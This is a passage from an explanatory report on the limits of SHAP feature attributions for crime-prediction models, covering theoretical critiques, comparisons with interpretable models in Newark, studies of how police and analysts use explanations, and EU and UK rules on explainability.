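The most disputed axiom is additivity, under which a player's share of two combined games is the sum of its shares in each. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) object that the sum of two games has no clear meaning. They quote a game theory textbook's description of the axiom as "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two".

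Without additivity, the remaining axioms allow other divisions, such as sharing the gap equally among all features that ever make a difference. For the cell with a recent burglary and a late-night venue, SHAP gives the burglary 2.7 of the 4.4 extra crimes and the venue 1.7. Equal sharing would give each 2.2.

Giving every feature equal credit is a poor explanation, though. If a model adds up separate effects, a feature that adds ten crimes to the prediction would get the same credit as one that adds a tenth of a crime. Kumar and colleagues accept that additivity seems necessary to avoid this.

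Their complaint is about models in which features interact. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features that both average zero. For a case with values of 1 and 6, the prediction is 6 and each feature has a SHAP value of 3. Raising the first feature by 1 would increase the prediction to 12, but raising the second by 1 would increase it only to 7. The equal SHAP values do not show this difference.

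### Is there only one division?

Shapley's proof applies to one game at a time, and the analyst's choice of value function determines the game. The analyst must also decide which features count as players, and the axioms don't specify how to choose them.

Kumar and colleagues show that adding a copy of a feature can change SHAP values even when the predictions stay the same. Suppose a city records each venue twice, once in a licensing register and once in a business directory. With one venue record, the conditional SHAP values for the cell with both features were 2.4 for the burglary and 2.0 for the venue. With two records, the burglary's value falls to 2.07 and each venue record has a value of 1.17, so the venue's total rises to 2.33 and outranks the burglary. The burglary loses credit because it adds less when the venue is already known, and it now comes after at least one venue record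 in two-thirds of the orders in which features are added, up from half.

Crime data rarely contain exact copies of a feature, but many features overlap. An analyst who includes five counts of past burglary instead of one may change the SHAP values of all the other features.

### When an irrelevant feature ranks first

Even if everyone accepted SHAP's axioms and agreed on the game, the resulting attributions might not answer the reader's question. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) compares SHAP with a logical standard based on sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the other features are. Each set must be minimal, meaning that dropping any feature would lose the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set.

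Their example is a decision tree with four yes-or-no features, here called A, B, C and D. The tree predicts 1 if A is "no" and exactly one of the others is "yes". Otherwise it predicts 0.

When all four features are "no", the prediction is 0. Changing only A would leave it at 0, so A is irrelevant in this case. Changing any one of B, C or D would make the prediction 1. But A has the largest SHAP value in magnitude, at +0.17, while B, C and D have −0.12 each.

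This happens because SHAP compares the case with the average over all 16 combinations of the features. The model predicts 1 for three of the 16, and A is "no" in all three. Learning that A is "no" therefore doubles the expected prediction, from 3/16 to 3/8. SHAP attributes that increase to A, even though the other features then bring the prediction down to 0.

Marques-Silva and Huang also checked all 65,534 models that have four yes-or-no features and don't always give the same answer. In 61.7% of these models, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in at least one case. But each model has 16 cases, and the problem occurred in only about 10% of all cases. An irrelevant feature ranked first, as in the example, in about 0.2% of cases.

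*A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that Shapley values can rank irrelevant features above relevant ones in models with any number of yes-or-no features, but it doesn't establish how common such models are. Its counts of these models also treat every possible model as equally likely, so they can't show how often the problem occurs in boosted trees trained on crime data.

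### When contributions cancel out

Conversely, a relevant feature can have a SHAP value of zero, as *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) shows. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) give an example with only two features in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*.

With the numbers rescaled to represent thefts, their tree predicts 6 thefts for any street with a railway station. For a street without a station, it predicts 8 if there is a bar and 0 if there is not. All four kinds of street are equally common, so the baseline is 5. For a street with both a station and a bar, the calculation is:

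| Order | Station adds | Bar adds |
|---|---|---|
| Station first, then bar | 6 − 5 = +1 | 6 − 6 = 0 |
| Bar first, then station | 6 − 7 = −1 | 7 − 5 = +2 |
| Average (the SHAP value) | 0 | +1 |

Closing the bar would leave the prediction for this street at 6, while closing the station would raise it to 8. Yet SHAP gives all the credit to the bar and a value of zero to the station, because the station's contributions of +1 and −1 cancel out.

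A zero on a force plot therefore does not prove that the model ignores a feature. Looking at more streets can help. The station's SHAP value is +2 on streets with a station and no bar, and −2 on streets with neither, so its mean absolute value over the four kinds of street is 1, and a chart for the whole city would show that the model uses the station feature.

### What one SHAP value can reveal about a change

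Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a broader result about using SHAP to predict how a model will respond to a change. Suppose an official wants to know whether one more street light would raise or lower the predicted crime on a street with 10 lights. Two models use only the number of lights:

| Model | 9 lights | 10 lights | 11 lights | Average for the city | SHAP value at 10 lights |
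|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 5 | 6 | 3 | +2 |
| Second | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | +2 |

The SHAP values are identical, but another light raises the prediction in one model and lowers it in the other.

Under the theorem, such pairs always exist if the models are flexible enough. For any behaviour near the case and any SHAP value, some model has both. The proof changes the model's predictions far from the case, which changes the average and therefore the SHAP value, but not the behaviour near the case. A person who knows only the SHAP value therefore has no guarantee of predicting that behaviour better than by guessing. The theorem covers any method whose values add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline and that treats each feature separately when the model has no interactions.

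This result describes the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten neural networks on each of several datasets and used SHAP to predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output. SHAP did little better than guessing, while LIME could do better on simple tables of data. They did not test boosted trees, and their formal conditions require models that can produce continuous slopes, which trees cannot because their output changes in steps. However, a tree could easily produce either of the street-light models.

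They recommend first defining the question and then testing it directly on the model. Here the analyst would rerun the model with 11 lights, which takes only one more prediction.

The theorem applies to someone who sees only the SHAP values for a single case. A SHAP dependence plot gives more information, as did the tests by Wang and colleagues, which tracked a feature's SHAP value as the feature changed.

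### Can a better value function repair SHAP?

Létoffé and colleagues blame these failures on the value function rather than on Shapley's formula. They propose a function that equals 1 if the known features guarantee the prediction and 0 otherwise. With this function, a feature gets a score of zero if and only if it is irrelevant.

In the four-feature tree, B, C and D would each get one-third and A would get zero. On the street with a station and a bar, the station would get 1 and the bar would get zero. The logical standard requires these answers.

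The corrected scores lose some of what makes SHAP useful. They no longer divide the predicted crimes among the features, and they cannot show whether a feature raised or lowered the prediction. For a model that predicts percentages, the analyst also has to decide how close two predictions must be to count as the same. If 27% counts as the same as 28%, a feature that makes only that difference is treated as irrelevant. The corrected scores can also be much harder to compute. For some types of model, ordinary SHAP values can be calculated quickly, but a fast method for the corrected scores probably does not exist.

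Létoffé and colleagues therefore tested a version that needs less computation, which applies the SHAP software to the simpler question of whether the prediction stays the same. Across 112 cases from six small decision trees, ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one in 43 cases, and the new version never did. But the trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, and the new version does not guarantee correct rankings.

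Another reply is that SHAP fails only if the reader wants to know something it does not measure. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) distinguish several meanings of an irrelevant feature: changing it does not change the model's output, it has no statistical association with the outcome, leaving it out does not make predictions worse, or changing it in the world has no effect. They argue that no one definition suits every purpose. The street lamps in the earlier example were irrelevant to the model's output but did affect burglary.

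This reply answers part of the criticism. Marques-Silva and Huang call the use of Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed", but their verdict depends on defining an important feature as one that helps to guarantee the prediction. SHAP gives a defensible answer to a different question, which is why a street's score differs from the city's average. However, that answer is an average over all the orders in which features could become known, and few officials ask for that. They usually want to know what would change the score, and the theorem shows that a single SHAP value may be unable to tell them.

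### The argument for models that need no explanation

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin made the best-known case against relying on post hoc explanations in her 2019 paper *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions*. An explanation that matched a model in every respect would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must leave something out. In a high-stakes decision, that omission could harm someone. Rudin argues that there is no good reason to take that risk if an interpretable model predicts about as well.

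The street-light models illustrate the first part of this argument. Their SHAP values were exact but did not show whether the prediction would rise or fall. Anyone who could read the models themselves would see that at once.

The claim about accuracy is empirical. Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, support it by noting that an analyst can look for a readable model in the Rashomon set, the set of models that predict almost equally well. They also quote the line "understandable models have understandable flaws" from a later paper by Rudin and colleagues.

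Finding the best small model used to be very hard, because there are so many possible subsets of features. But according to Vidal and Ferry, the best software for such problems has become between a thousand and a million times faster since the early 2000s, partly because of better hardware. For regression, it can now find the best subset from hundreds or even a few thousand features.

*Explainable Machine Learning for Broadband Adoption Disparities* argues that Rudin's objection applies to decisions about individuals, not to screening policies across many places. The study does not test this claim directly, but one of its checks is relevant. Its highest-ranked feature was income multiplied by education. When this and 13 other combined features were removed, the retrained model was just as accurate, and income and the share of adults without a high school diploma ranked first and second. The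 ranking of individual features changed, but income and education still contributed most to the predictions.

The study also shows how a large difference in accuracy can shrink when a model is used to make a decision. Boosted trees had an R² of 0.53, compared with 0.38 for the best linear model. But when the boosted model was used to pick the 10% of areas with the worst shortfall in internet subscriptions, its choices contained 38.0% of the national shortfall. Picking the areas with the lowest incomes captured 35.2%.

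Policing includes both kinds of decision. A planner who uses SHAP to choose citywide research topics is screening policies. A forecast that sends officers to one street tonight affects the people on that street, and a reoffending score affects one person. Rudin's argument is much stronger for the forecast and the score.

### The Newark comparison

Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana tested whether simple models really do cost accuracy in crime prediction. They trained and tested every model on the same Newark data, from 2020 to 2023. Their XGBoost model had 500 trees. They compared it with several simpler models, including:

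- an explainable boosting machine, which adds up a separate curve for each feature
- a regression limited to ten terms
- a risk score with at most ten items, each worth a whole number of points
- a density map, which predicts crime from past crime in and around a cell and the average for its census tract

The AUCs were:

| Model | Aggravated assault and homicide | Burglary | Robbery | Theft | Vehicle theft |
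|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable boosting machine | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| XGBoost | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Ten-term regression | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Ten-item risk score | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Density map | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

XGBoost never outperformed all the other models, and the risk score was never more than four points behind the best model. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana conclude that choosing an interpretable model here reduces accuracy only slightly.

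AUC averages over every cut-off, though, and a police force can patrol only a few cells. If a force patrolled the 10% of cells with the highest predicted risk of assault or homicide, it would cover 39% of the cell-months with such a crime using the explainable boosting machine, 37% using XGBoost, 33% using the regression and 31% using the risk score. The test data had 716 such cell-months, so the force would cover about 280 with the explainable boosting machine and about 220 with the risk score. A force might reasonably consider that difference important, but it would not be a reason to prefer XGBoost, because the explainable boosting machine did better.

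Even the best model would have to flag about 1,200 cell-months to find half of those with an assault or homicide, and about 840 of the flagged cell-months (70%) had no such crime. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana warn against allocating resources based on these predictions alone.

### How far the Newark result can be trusted

The paper reports that 80% of the data was used for training and 20% for testing, but not whether the researchers split it by date or at random. The figures suggest a random split. The training set has 31,565 of the 39,456 cell-months, which is 80% to the nearest cell-month. Since 80% of four years is 38.4 months, a split by date would have had to divide one month's data between training and testing.

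With a random split, the model could train on a cell's crimes in February and April and then be tested on March. This tests whether it can fill in gaps in the past, which is easier than forecasting, so all the AUCs may overestimate future accuracy. The ranking could also change, because flexible models are better at memorising the crime patterns of particular cells. Testing on later months could reduce or increase XGBoost's lead over the simple models.

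Evidence from other places is limited, and some of it favors more complex models. Boosted trees predicted better than regressions in the Beijing violence study and the Georgia parole study, and Wheeler and Steenbeek's random forest predicted better in Dallas than a density map and a model based on nearby places. But none of these comparisons included an explainable boosting machine or a modern risk score, so they do not show that a good interpretable model would have predicted less well.

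A police force can check this for its own city by training both kinds of model on earlier years and testing them on the most recent year. For each model, it can take the cells ranked highest for risk, up to the number officers can patrol, and count the crimes that occurred there.

### How to read a risk score

A risk score works like a checklist. The reader adds up the points and looks up the total in a table. The Newark score for aggravated assault and homicide has these items:

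| Item | Points |
|---|---|
| Born in US | 1 |
| Single householder | 1 |
| Car repair business | 1 |
| Recent crime in the surrounding area | 1 |
| Recent crime in neighbouring cells | 1 |
| One particular census tract | 2 |
| Cell number 42 | 5 |
| Cell number 766 | 5 |

A cell with 2 points has a predicted risk of 50.0%, a cell with 3 points 61.8%, and a cell with 4 points 72.4%. Each additional point multiplies the predicted odds of a crime by about 1.6, whatever the cell's starting score.

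The table looks much easier to understand than 500 trees, but it doesn't give the number of single householders a cell needs to earn the point. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana converted their census features to standard deviations from the average, so a cell probably earns the point for each standard deviation, which is hard to work out by hand. The percentages are also too high to be real probabilities. A total of zero means a risk of 27.6%, but only 9% of cell-months had such a crime.

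The feature labels are uncertain too. The paper's list of census features pairs "Total population" with a code for median age, and "In labor force, employed" with a code for people born in the United States, so "Born in US" may measure something else. The 5 points for cell 42 also raise its risk from 27.6% to 80.9% based only on which cell it is.

Researchers can misread a simple model just as they can misread a SHAP chart. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana write that the share of residents born in the United States is the most important term in their ten-term regression, but in their own table its coefficient is 0.071, compared with 0.314 for recent crime in the surrounding area. An outsider can find this mistake quickly because the whole regression fits in one table.

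### How to read an explainable boosting machine

An explainable boosting machine also consists of many small trees, but each tree uses only one feature or a selected pair. The software can therefore combine all the trees for a feature into a single curve, which shows how much each value of that feature adds to the log-odds. A cell's predicted log-odds is a constant plus the height of each curve at that cell's values.

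Suppose the constant is −2.9, three past burglaries add 1.2 and a railway station adds 0.4. The total is −1.3, or a risk of about 21%. Without the station it would be −1.7, or about 15%. The reader can see directly what would change the prediction, but cannot reliably learn this from one SHAP value from an ordinary boosted model.

If such a model has no paired features, the objections about interactions don't apply. Each feature adds the same amount regardless of the order in which features are added, so there is nothing to average and no contributions can cancel out. A feature's interventional SHAP value is the height of its curve at the cell's value, minus the curve's average height over the reference set. SHAP is therefore least controversial for these models, but they also need it least because their curves already show each feature's effect.

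However, these models are not always easy to read. The Newark model has a curve for every feature, and Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana do not consider it fully interpretable because it has too many parts. A reader can check any one curve but would struggle to keep all of them in mind.

### Simple models do not reveal causes either

A coefficient, a point or a curve describes how the model uses a feature, just as a SHAP value does. Late-night venues caused no thefts in the earlier example, but a regression with venues as its only feature would still have a coefficient of 1.6 thefts.

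The ten-term regression for Newark has a positive coefficient for median earnings, so it predicts a higher risk of assault or homicide where earnings are higher and the other terms are equal. Few people would conclude that raising wages causes assaults. The coefficient depends on which other features are in the model, and perhaps on whether the label is correct.

Simple models also differ in which features they include. Unlike the regression, the risk score leaves out earnings and includes car repair businesses. A third model, which uses ten yes-or-no rules, relies heavily on residents' ages and had the same AUC as the risk score for assault and homicide. When several features carry similar information, a limit of ten terms forces the software to drop some of them, so a feature's absence isn't evidence that it has no effect on crime.

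If Newark closed its car repair businesses because they add a point to the risk score, it would have no better evidence for doing so than a city that closed its bars because of a SHAP chart. Tissandier and Gimenez-Santana, however, suggest that practitioners can use the models themselves to identify factors that policy could act on.

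## Do SHAP values give officers, officials and the people affected what they need?

An exact SHAP value can still be useless to the person reading it. Researchers test whether explanations help by comparing the decisions people make on the same task with and without them. In the experiments below, explanations often changed people's reasoning or confidence but did not make their decisions more accurate. Only one experiment was about policing, and none tested people who were the subject of a prediction.

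### Early tests of SHAP on readers

Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy (2019), in *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing*, tested whether SHAP helps people check a model's alerts. In their first experiment, 102 undergraduates saw details of people whom a random forest had predicted to earn more than $50,000 a year, and judged whether each prediction was right. They answered first with only the person's details and the model's score, then again with SHAP values. They were right 59% of the time without SHAP and 61% with it. The difference was not statistically significant, and a further test indicated that any real difference was smaller than five percentage points.

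A second experiment, with 57 participants and a model of school grades, also found no significant difference in accuracy. But seeing SHAP values changed the reasons people gave. For one pupil, 11 of the 29 participants who saw SHAP values mentioned absences, compared with 2 of the 20 who did not. A large SHAP value can draw attention to a feature that readers would otherwise overlook, but this improves a decision only if the feature is worth considering.

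Participants in the first experiment also said that when an explanation matched their intuition, they took it as evidence that the prediction was right. When it did not, they usually adjusted the model's score in their heads. A police officer might do the same, and the result would then depend on how good the officer's intuition is.

A study of homicide in Belém, Brazil, suggests that expert intuitions can differ widely. Ribeiro Filho, Carneiro and colleagues (2022), in *Black Box Model Explanations and the Expectation of Human Interpretation*, used a random forest to predict whether a neighbourhood would have a homicide in the next month. Its 35 features were the month and the counts of 34 types of crime or incident. Six explanation methods, including SHAP, ranked the features, and six security experts each ranked the ten they thought most related to homicide.

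The experts chose 16 features between them, and 12 of these were in at least one method's top ten. The researchers conclude that the methods met 75% of the experts' expectations. However, the top tens together included 21 of the 35 features, so 16 features chosen at random would have included about 10 from those lists. The experts also disagreed with one another, with an average rank correlation of only 0.04. Five of them chose threats, which SHAP ranked first, but none chose traffic damage, which SHAP ranked eighth.

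Agreement with the experts would not have shown that SHAP was right, because the experts said what they thought was related to homicide in Belém, while SHAP measured what the model used.

### More confidence without more accuracy

*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of defining Shapley values in a larger experiment. In it, 37 people, some of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews. The cases came from five datasets on fraud and other risks, and the models were logistic regressions and gradient-boosted trees. Participants saw the model's score, sometimes with a bar chart of Shapley values and written reasons, and decided whether the case was a risk.

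None of the eight versions significantly improved accuracy, though the estimates were imprecise enough that a modest benefit or harm is possible. But three versions clearly made people more confident. Compared with no explanation, the odds of reporting a higher level of confidence were 58% higher with conditional values and 11% higher with interventional values, although the second increase was not statistically significant. The choice of value function can therefore affect how confident readers feel as well as which features rank first.

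Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn of automation bias, in which people rely on a system more than its accuracy justifies. Most of them work at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company, and their participants did a task similar to the company's own work. Patrol officers have different information and less time, so the bias could be stronger or weaker among them.

Research on other kinds of explanation is more mixed. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) reports that explanations made people rely more on AI in several studies, whether or not it was right, but reduced excessive reliance and improved decisions in others.

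### Choosing where to patrol

The experiment closest to police work is by Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*. They recruited 12 retired Dutch police officers and 180 people with no police experience. In each of eight rounds, participants read investigation notes and chose a hotspot to patrol. They then saw an AI assistant's choice and could change their own.

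Some participants saw only the assistant's choice, while others also saw an explanation as text, a graphic or both. The explanations listed percentage contributions from factors such as past crime and geography, much as a SHAP chart does. However, the researchers wrote them for the experiment instead of calculating them from a model. They also decided in advance which hotspot was correct, and the assistant was right in four of the eight rounds.

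Participants therefore had to work out when to follow the assistant, and no type of explanation helped them do so. On average, the officers chose correctly in four rounds and the other participants in three. The officers did no better than if they had always followed the assistant. Officers who saw text and graphics together reported more trust in the assistant, averaging 61 on a scale from −100 to 100, compared with 41 for the other officers. This difference is weak evidence because only 12 officers were divided among four versions. Among the other participants, who were a larger group, explanations did not significantly change trust.

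Some comments suggest that the explanations did not help because readers had already made up their minds or gave up on understanding them. Half of the officers said they had reasoned for themselves before looking at the assistant's recommendation. Twelve of the other participants said they accepted the assistant's answer when an explanation was hard to follow.

### What happens inside police forces

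In practice, several people may handle a prediction before it reaches a patrol. Beer, Mindlin and colleagues, in *Dialogue-based XAI for predictive policing*, studied this process in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia. A central team called SKALA predicts burglary risk for residential areas each week. Regional police analysts evaluate the predictions and pass them on to operational units, which may then patrol the risk areas more intensively.

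In early 2025, the researchers gave four of these analysts a tool that answered questions about the predictions. It used LIME and other methods, but not SHAP. The researchers had no access to SKALA's own random forest, so the tool explained a stand-in model they had trained to imitate it. The stand-in missed about half to three-quarters of the risk areas, so some of the tool's explanations may not have matched the real model.

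The analysts liked seeing information they had not had before, and two said the tool helped them understand the model better. But they found many of the features too "scientific". The model used statistics such as the number of offences within a certain distance and period, whereas the analysts think in terms of offenders, victims and seasons. One said an understandable reason would be that burglars leave an area alone because its residents cannot afford expensive watches.

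SHAP would have the same difficulty. If a feature is the average time between offences within 400 metres, an exact SHAP value does not make that feature any more meaningful to an officer. The story about watches is also a claim about what causes burglary, and a SHAP chart cannot support such a claim.

A language model could easily write such a story, but a more readable explanation may not lead to better decisions. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports an experiment with 6,400 trials on census and student data. The type of explanation affected how often people followed the AI's prediction but made no significant difference to their accuracy.

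Beer and colleagues also describe earlier research by Waardenburg and colleagues on the Dutch police. Intelligence officers acted as go-betweens for the data scientists who built a model and the police who used its predictions, and eventually replaced the model's predictions with their own. In such a force, a SHAP chart could correctly explain a prediction that had no influence on where officers went. Anyone who wants to understand the patrols would also need a record of what the intelligence officers changed and why.

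Explanations may not have persuaded those officers to keep the model's predictions. In a 2023 study by Selten and colleagues, which Beer and colleagues also summarise, police officers tended to accept recommendations that matched their intuition and were unlikely to change their minds when one did not, even with an explanation.

### An officer deciding whether to act

An officer needs a reason to act on a prediction or to hold back. SHAP can help when the officer knows something that is missing from the data. Suppose a street has a predicted assault risk of 12%, and SHAP attributes 5 percentage points of this to a nightclub that closed last week. The officer has good reason to doubt the prediction and can ask an analyst to rerun the model without the club.

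Without such knowledge, a chart is of little use to the officer. It does not show how often similar predictions have been right, which matters more for deciding whether to spend an hour on the street. It also does not show what to do there, and the Philadelphia trial suggests that the type of patrol matters.

A force could instead give officers a short note with the predicted risk, the share of similar predictions that were followed by a crime, and a recommended action. It could make SHAP values available to anyone who wants to check the reasons for a prediction. This would suit the German analysts, two of whom said they would use the tool selectively, to answer questions or learn about the model.

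### An official choosing a policy

SHAP values cannot show an official what a policy measure would achieve. They are more useful for the narrower decision of whether to keep relying on a model.

Suppose a chart shows that recorded shop robberies contribute heavily to a city's forecasts, and police have just received new instructions on how to record them. An official can expect the forecasts to change even if crime does not, and can ask for a new test of the model. The official could also find that the model relies mainly on last year's crime counts, and ask whether a simple map of those counts would predict crime as well.

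In both cases the chart raises a question that someone has to answer with other evidence. The experiments on confidence suggest that an official who has seen a clear chart may feel more certain about the model without having learned anything about its accuracy.

### A person contesting a decision

Someone affected by a prediction needs grounds to challenge it. SHAP values can help a person with a risk score find an error in their data. Suppose a model gives a man on parole a 45% risk of reoffending, and a SHAP chart attributes 6 percentage points of that to his four past arrests. One of those arrests was of someone else with the same name. When an analyst corrects the record and reruns the model, his predicted risk falls to 38%. If the parole service supervises people more closely above 40%, the error put him under closer supervision.

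The chart pointed to the arrests, but only the rerun showed that correcting them would bring the score below the cut-off. Besides the chart, he would therefore need the feature values the model used, the cut-off and a way to have the score recalculated. A chart of only the top five features could leave out the one with the wrong value.

Even with all this information, he could challenge only the score. If a parole officer had already decided on closer supervision for another reason, the man would need to know that reason.

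Residents of a heavily patrolled street have a harder task, because a place-based model has no personal record for them to correct. Their best argument may be that police record a larger share of crime there than elsewhere, but they would need patrol records and victim surveys to show this.

### What EU law requires

Since 2 February 2025, the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has banned police from using an AI system to predict whether a person will commit a crime if the prediction rests solely on profiling or on an assessment of personality traits. The ban does not cover systems that support a human assessment already based on objective, verifiable facts linked directly to a crime. It also does not cover an ordinary map of burglary risk, because its wording concerns predictions about people.

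The Act treats other systems that assess a person's risk of offending or reoffending as high-risk. Their developers must make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system significantly affects them, with some exceptions. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision.

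The Act originally set most of these duties to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as policing. A force relying on a later date should check that it applies to each duty, because the right to an explanation is in a different part of the Act from the technical requirements.

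The Act does not name SHAP or treat any explanation method as sufficient. A SHAP chart could be part of an explanation to the man on parole, but it would not show what role the score played in his supervision. For their research on explanations, Mehrotra and colleagues recruited retired officers partly because serving officers hesitated to take part while people were debating the Act.

US state legislatures and police departments are still developing their rules for AI in policing, according to *AI In Policing Surges While Rules And Oversight Lag Behind* (Watford, 2026). Some US legal scholars and civil liberties advocates worry that AI will make evidence harder to challenge in court.

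### The British covenant and a study of romance fraud

In 2023, British police chiefs published a Covenant for Using Artificial Intelligence in Policing. Its six principles are that AI should be lawful, transparent, explainable, responsible, accountable and robust. None specifies an explanation method, so developers have to decide what counts as explainable.

In *Statistical Crime Linkage*, Judd, Tansell and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict whether the same suspect had committed two romance frauds, in which an offender pretends to love a victim to get money. Their 61 solved cases made 1,830 pairs, about 5% of which shared a suspect. They rated several types of model for explainability, meaning roughly how well a person can understand the output and how the model reached it. They also rated transparency, meaning how easily outside experts can reproduce and test the method.

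| Model | Explainability | Transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | Adequate | Adequate |
| Penalised regression, which shrinks the coefficients | Moderate | Adequate |
| XGBoost | Adequate | Moderate |
| Support vector machine | Limited | Moderate |
| Support vector machine with SHAP | Moderate | Moderate |

Judd and colleagues rated XGBoost's explainability without SHAP, on the grounds that it produces a single decision tree that is easy to read. This is wrong, because XGBoost adds up many trees, and their own model used 300 rounds of boosting. They also rated it as more explainable than a penalised regression, whose coefficients would fit in one table.

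SHAP made a difference only to the support vector machine, a model that draws a boundary between linked and unlinked pairs. It raised the model's explainability from limited to moderate. The researchers recommended a version of this model because it missed the fewest linked pairs, and they described it as explainable and transparent with the help of Shapley values.

The recommended model had an AUC of 0.50, no better than chance at ranking pairs. At the cut-off the researchers chose, it found 15 of the 18 linked pairs in the test data but wrongly flagged 190 of the 348 unlinked pairs. XGBoost had an AUC of 0.59, found 13 linked pairs and wrongly flagged 156 unlinked ones. The researchers also chose each model's settings using the test data, so these figures may be too favourable.

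They then applied the recommended model to 300 unsolved cases. It predicted that 17,729 of the 44,850 possible pairs, or 40%, shared a suspect, about eight times the share in the solved cases. The SHAP table for this model ranks all 51 features, with the total amount stolen and a male suspect at the top. A SHAP table can look just as orderly for a poor model as for a good one, so an investigator could easily mistake this one for a list of clues to which frauds are connected.

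Judd and colleagues assessed only two of the six principles in detail. A police force that follows the Covenant would also have to ask whether the model is robust, and the AUC is a strong reason to doubt that it is.

### What to publish with a SHAP chart

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist is a good starting point for deciding what should accompany a chart. They offer it as a proposal, not an agreed standard. For a chart from a crime model, the items would be:

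| Item | What the publisher should state |
|---|---|
| 1. Model and output | The type of model, its training data, and whether the values are in crimes, percentage points or log-odds |
| 2. Features | What each feature measures, any grouping, and whether the chart ignores signs |
| 3. Reference set | The places, people and dates behind the baseline |
| 4. Value function | Interventional, conditional or path-dependent |
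| 5. Calculation | The algorithm, such as TreeSHAP, and any sampling |
| 6. Axioms | Which mathematical guarantees apply |
| 7. Uncertainty | Sampling error, random seeds and how much the values vary |
| 8. Sanity check | Whether the explanation changes when someone scrambles the model or the outcomes in its training data |
| 9. Quality measures | How closely the explanation follows the model's behaviour, and how stable it is |
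| 10. Known problems | Correlated features, causal misreading and anything else likely to mislead |

Sarpong and Commey illustrate the checklist with a one-paragraph example, a TreeSHAP explanation of a credit model. They disclose that income and the debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. They also claim that the explanation has no sampling error, although it uses a sample of 1,000 reference cases.

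The first four items belong next to the chart, because readers cannot interpret the chart without them. Most of the others can go in a technical note. The quality measures in item 9 can help developers find faults, but they do not show whether a chart helps its readers. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested several such measures and found that better results were not associated with greater clarity or confidence.

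The checklist is for research on explanations, so it leaves out some things a policy reader needs. It does not require reporting the model's accuracy, so the romance fraud model could have met all ten items with an AUC of 0.50. A publisher should add the model's accuracy on later data and compare it with that of a simple alternative, such as a map of past crime. It should also say how completely police record the crime in question, what officers do with the predictions, and how someone can contest them.

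For an invented burglary model, the text under the chart might read:

> The chart shows the average size of each feature's contribution to predicted burglary risk in June 2026, in percentage points, ignoring whether it raised or lowered the risk. The model is XGBoost, trained on burglaries that police recorded from 2021 to 2024. We compared each cell with 1,000 randomly chosen cell-months from the whole city in 2024, using interventional TreeSHAP. The bars show the middle 90% of values from 200 retrained models. In 2025, the 5% of cells with the highest predictions had 21% of recorded burglaries. Choosing the same number of cells from a map of the previous year's burglaries would have captured 19%. A survey suggests that victims report about two-thirds of burglaries, with lower rates in the east of the city. The chart does not show what causes burglary or what would prevent it. Police use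 the predictions to plan evening patrols, and residents can ask for the data on their street and report errors.
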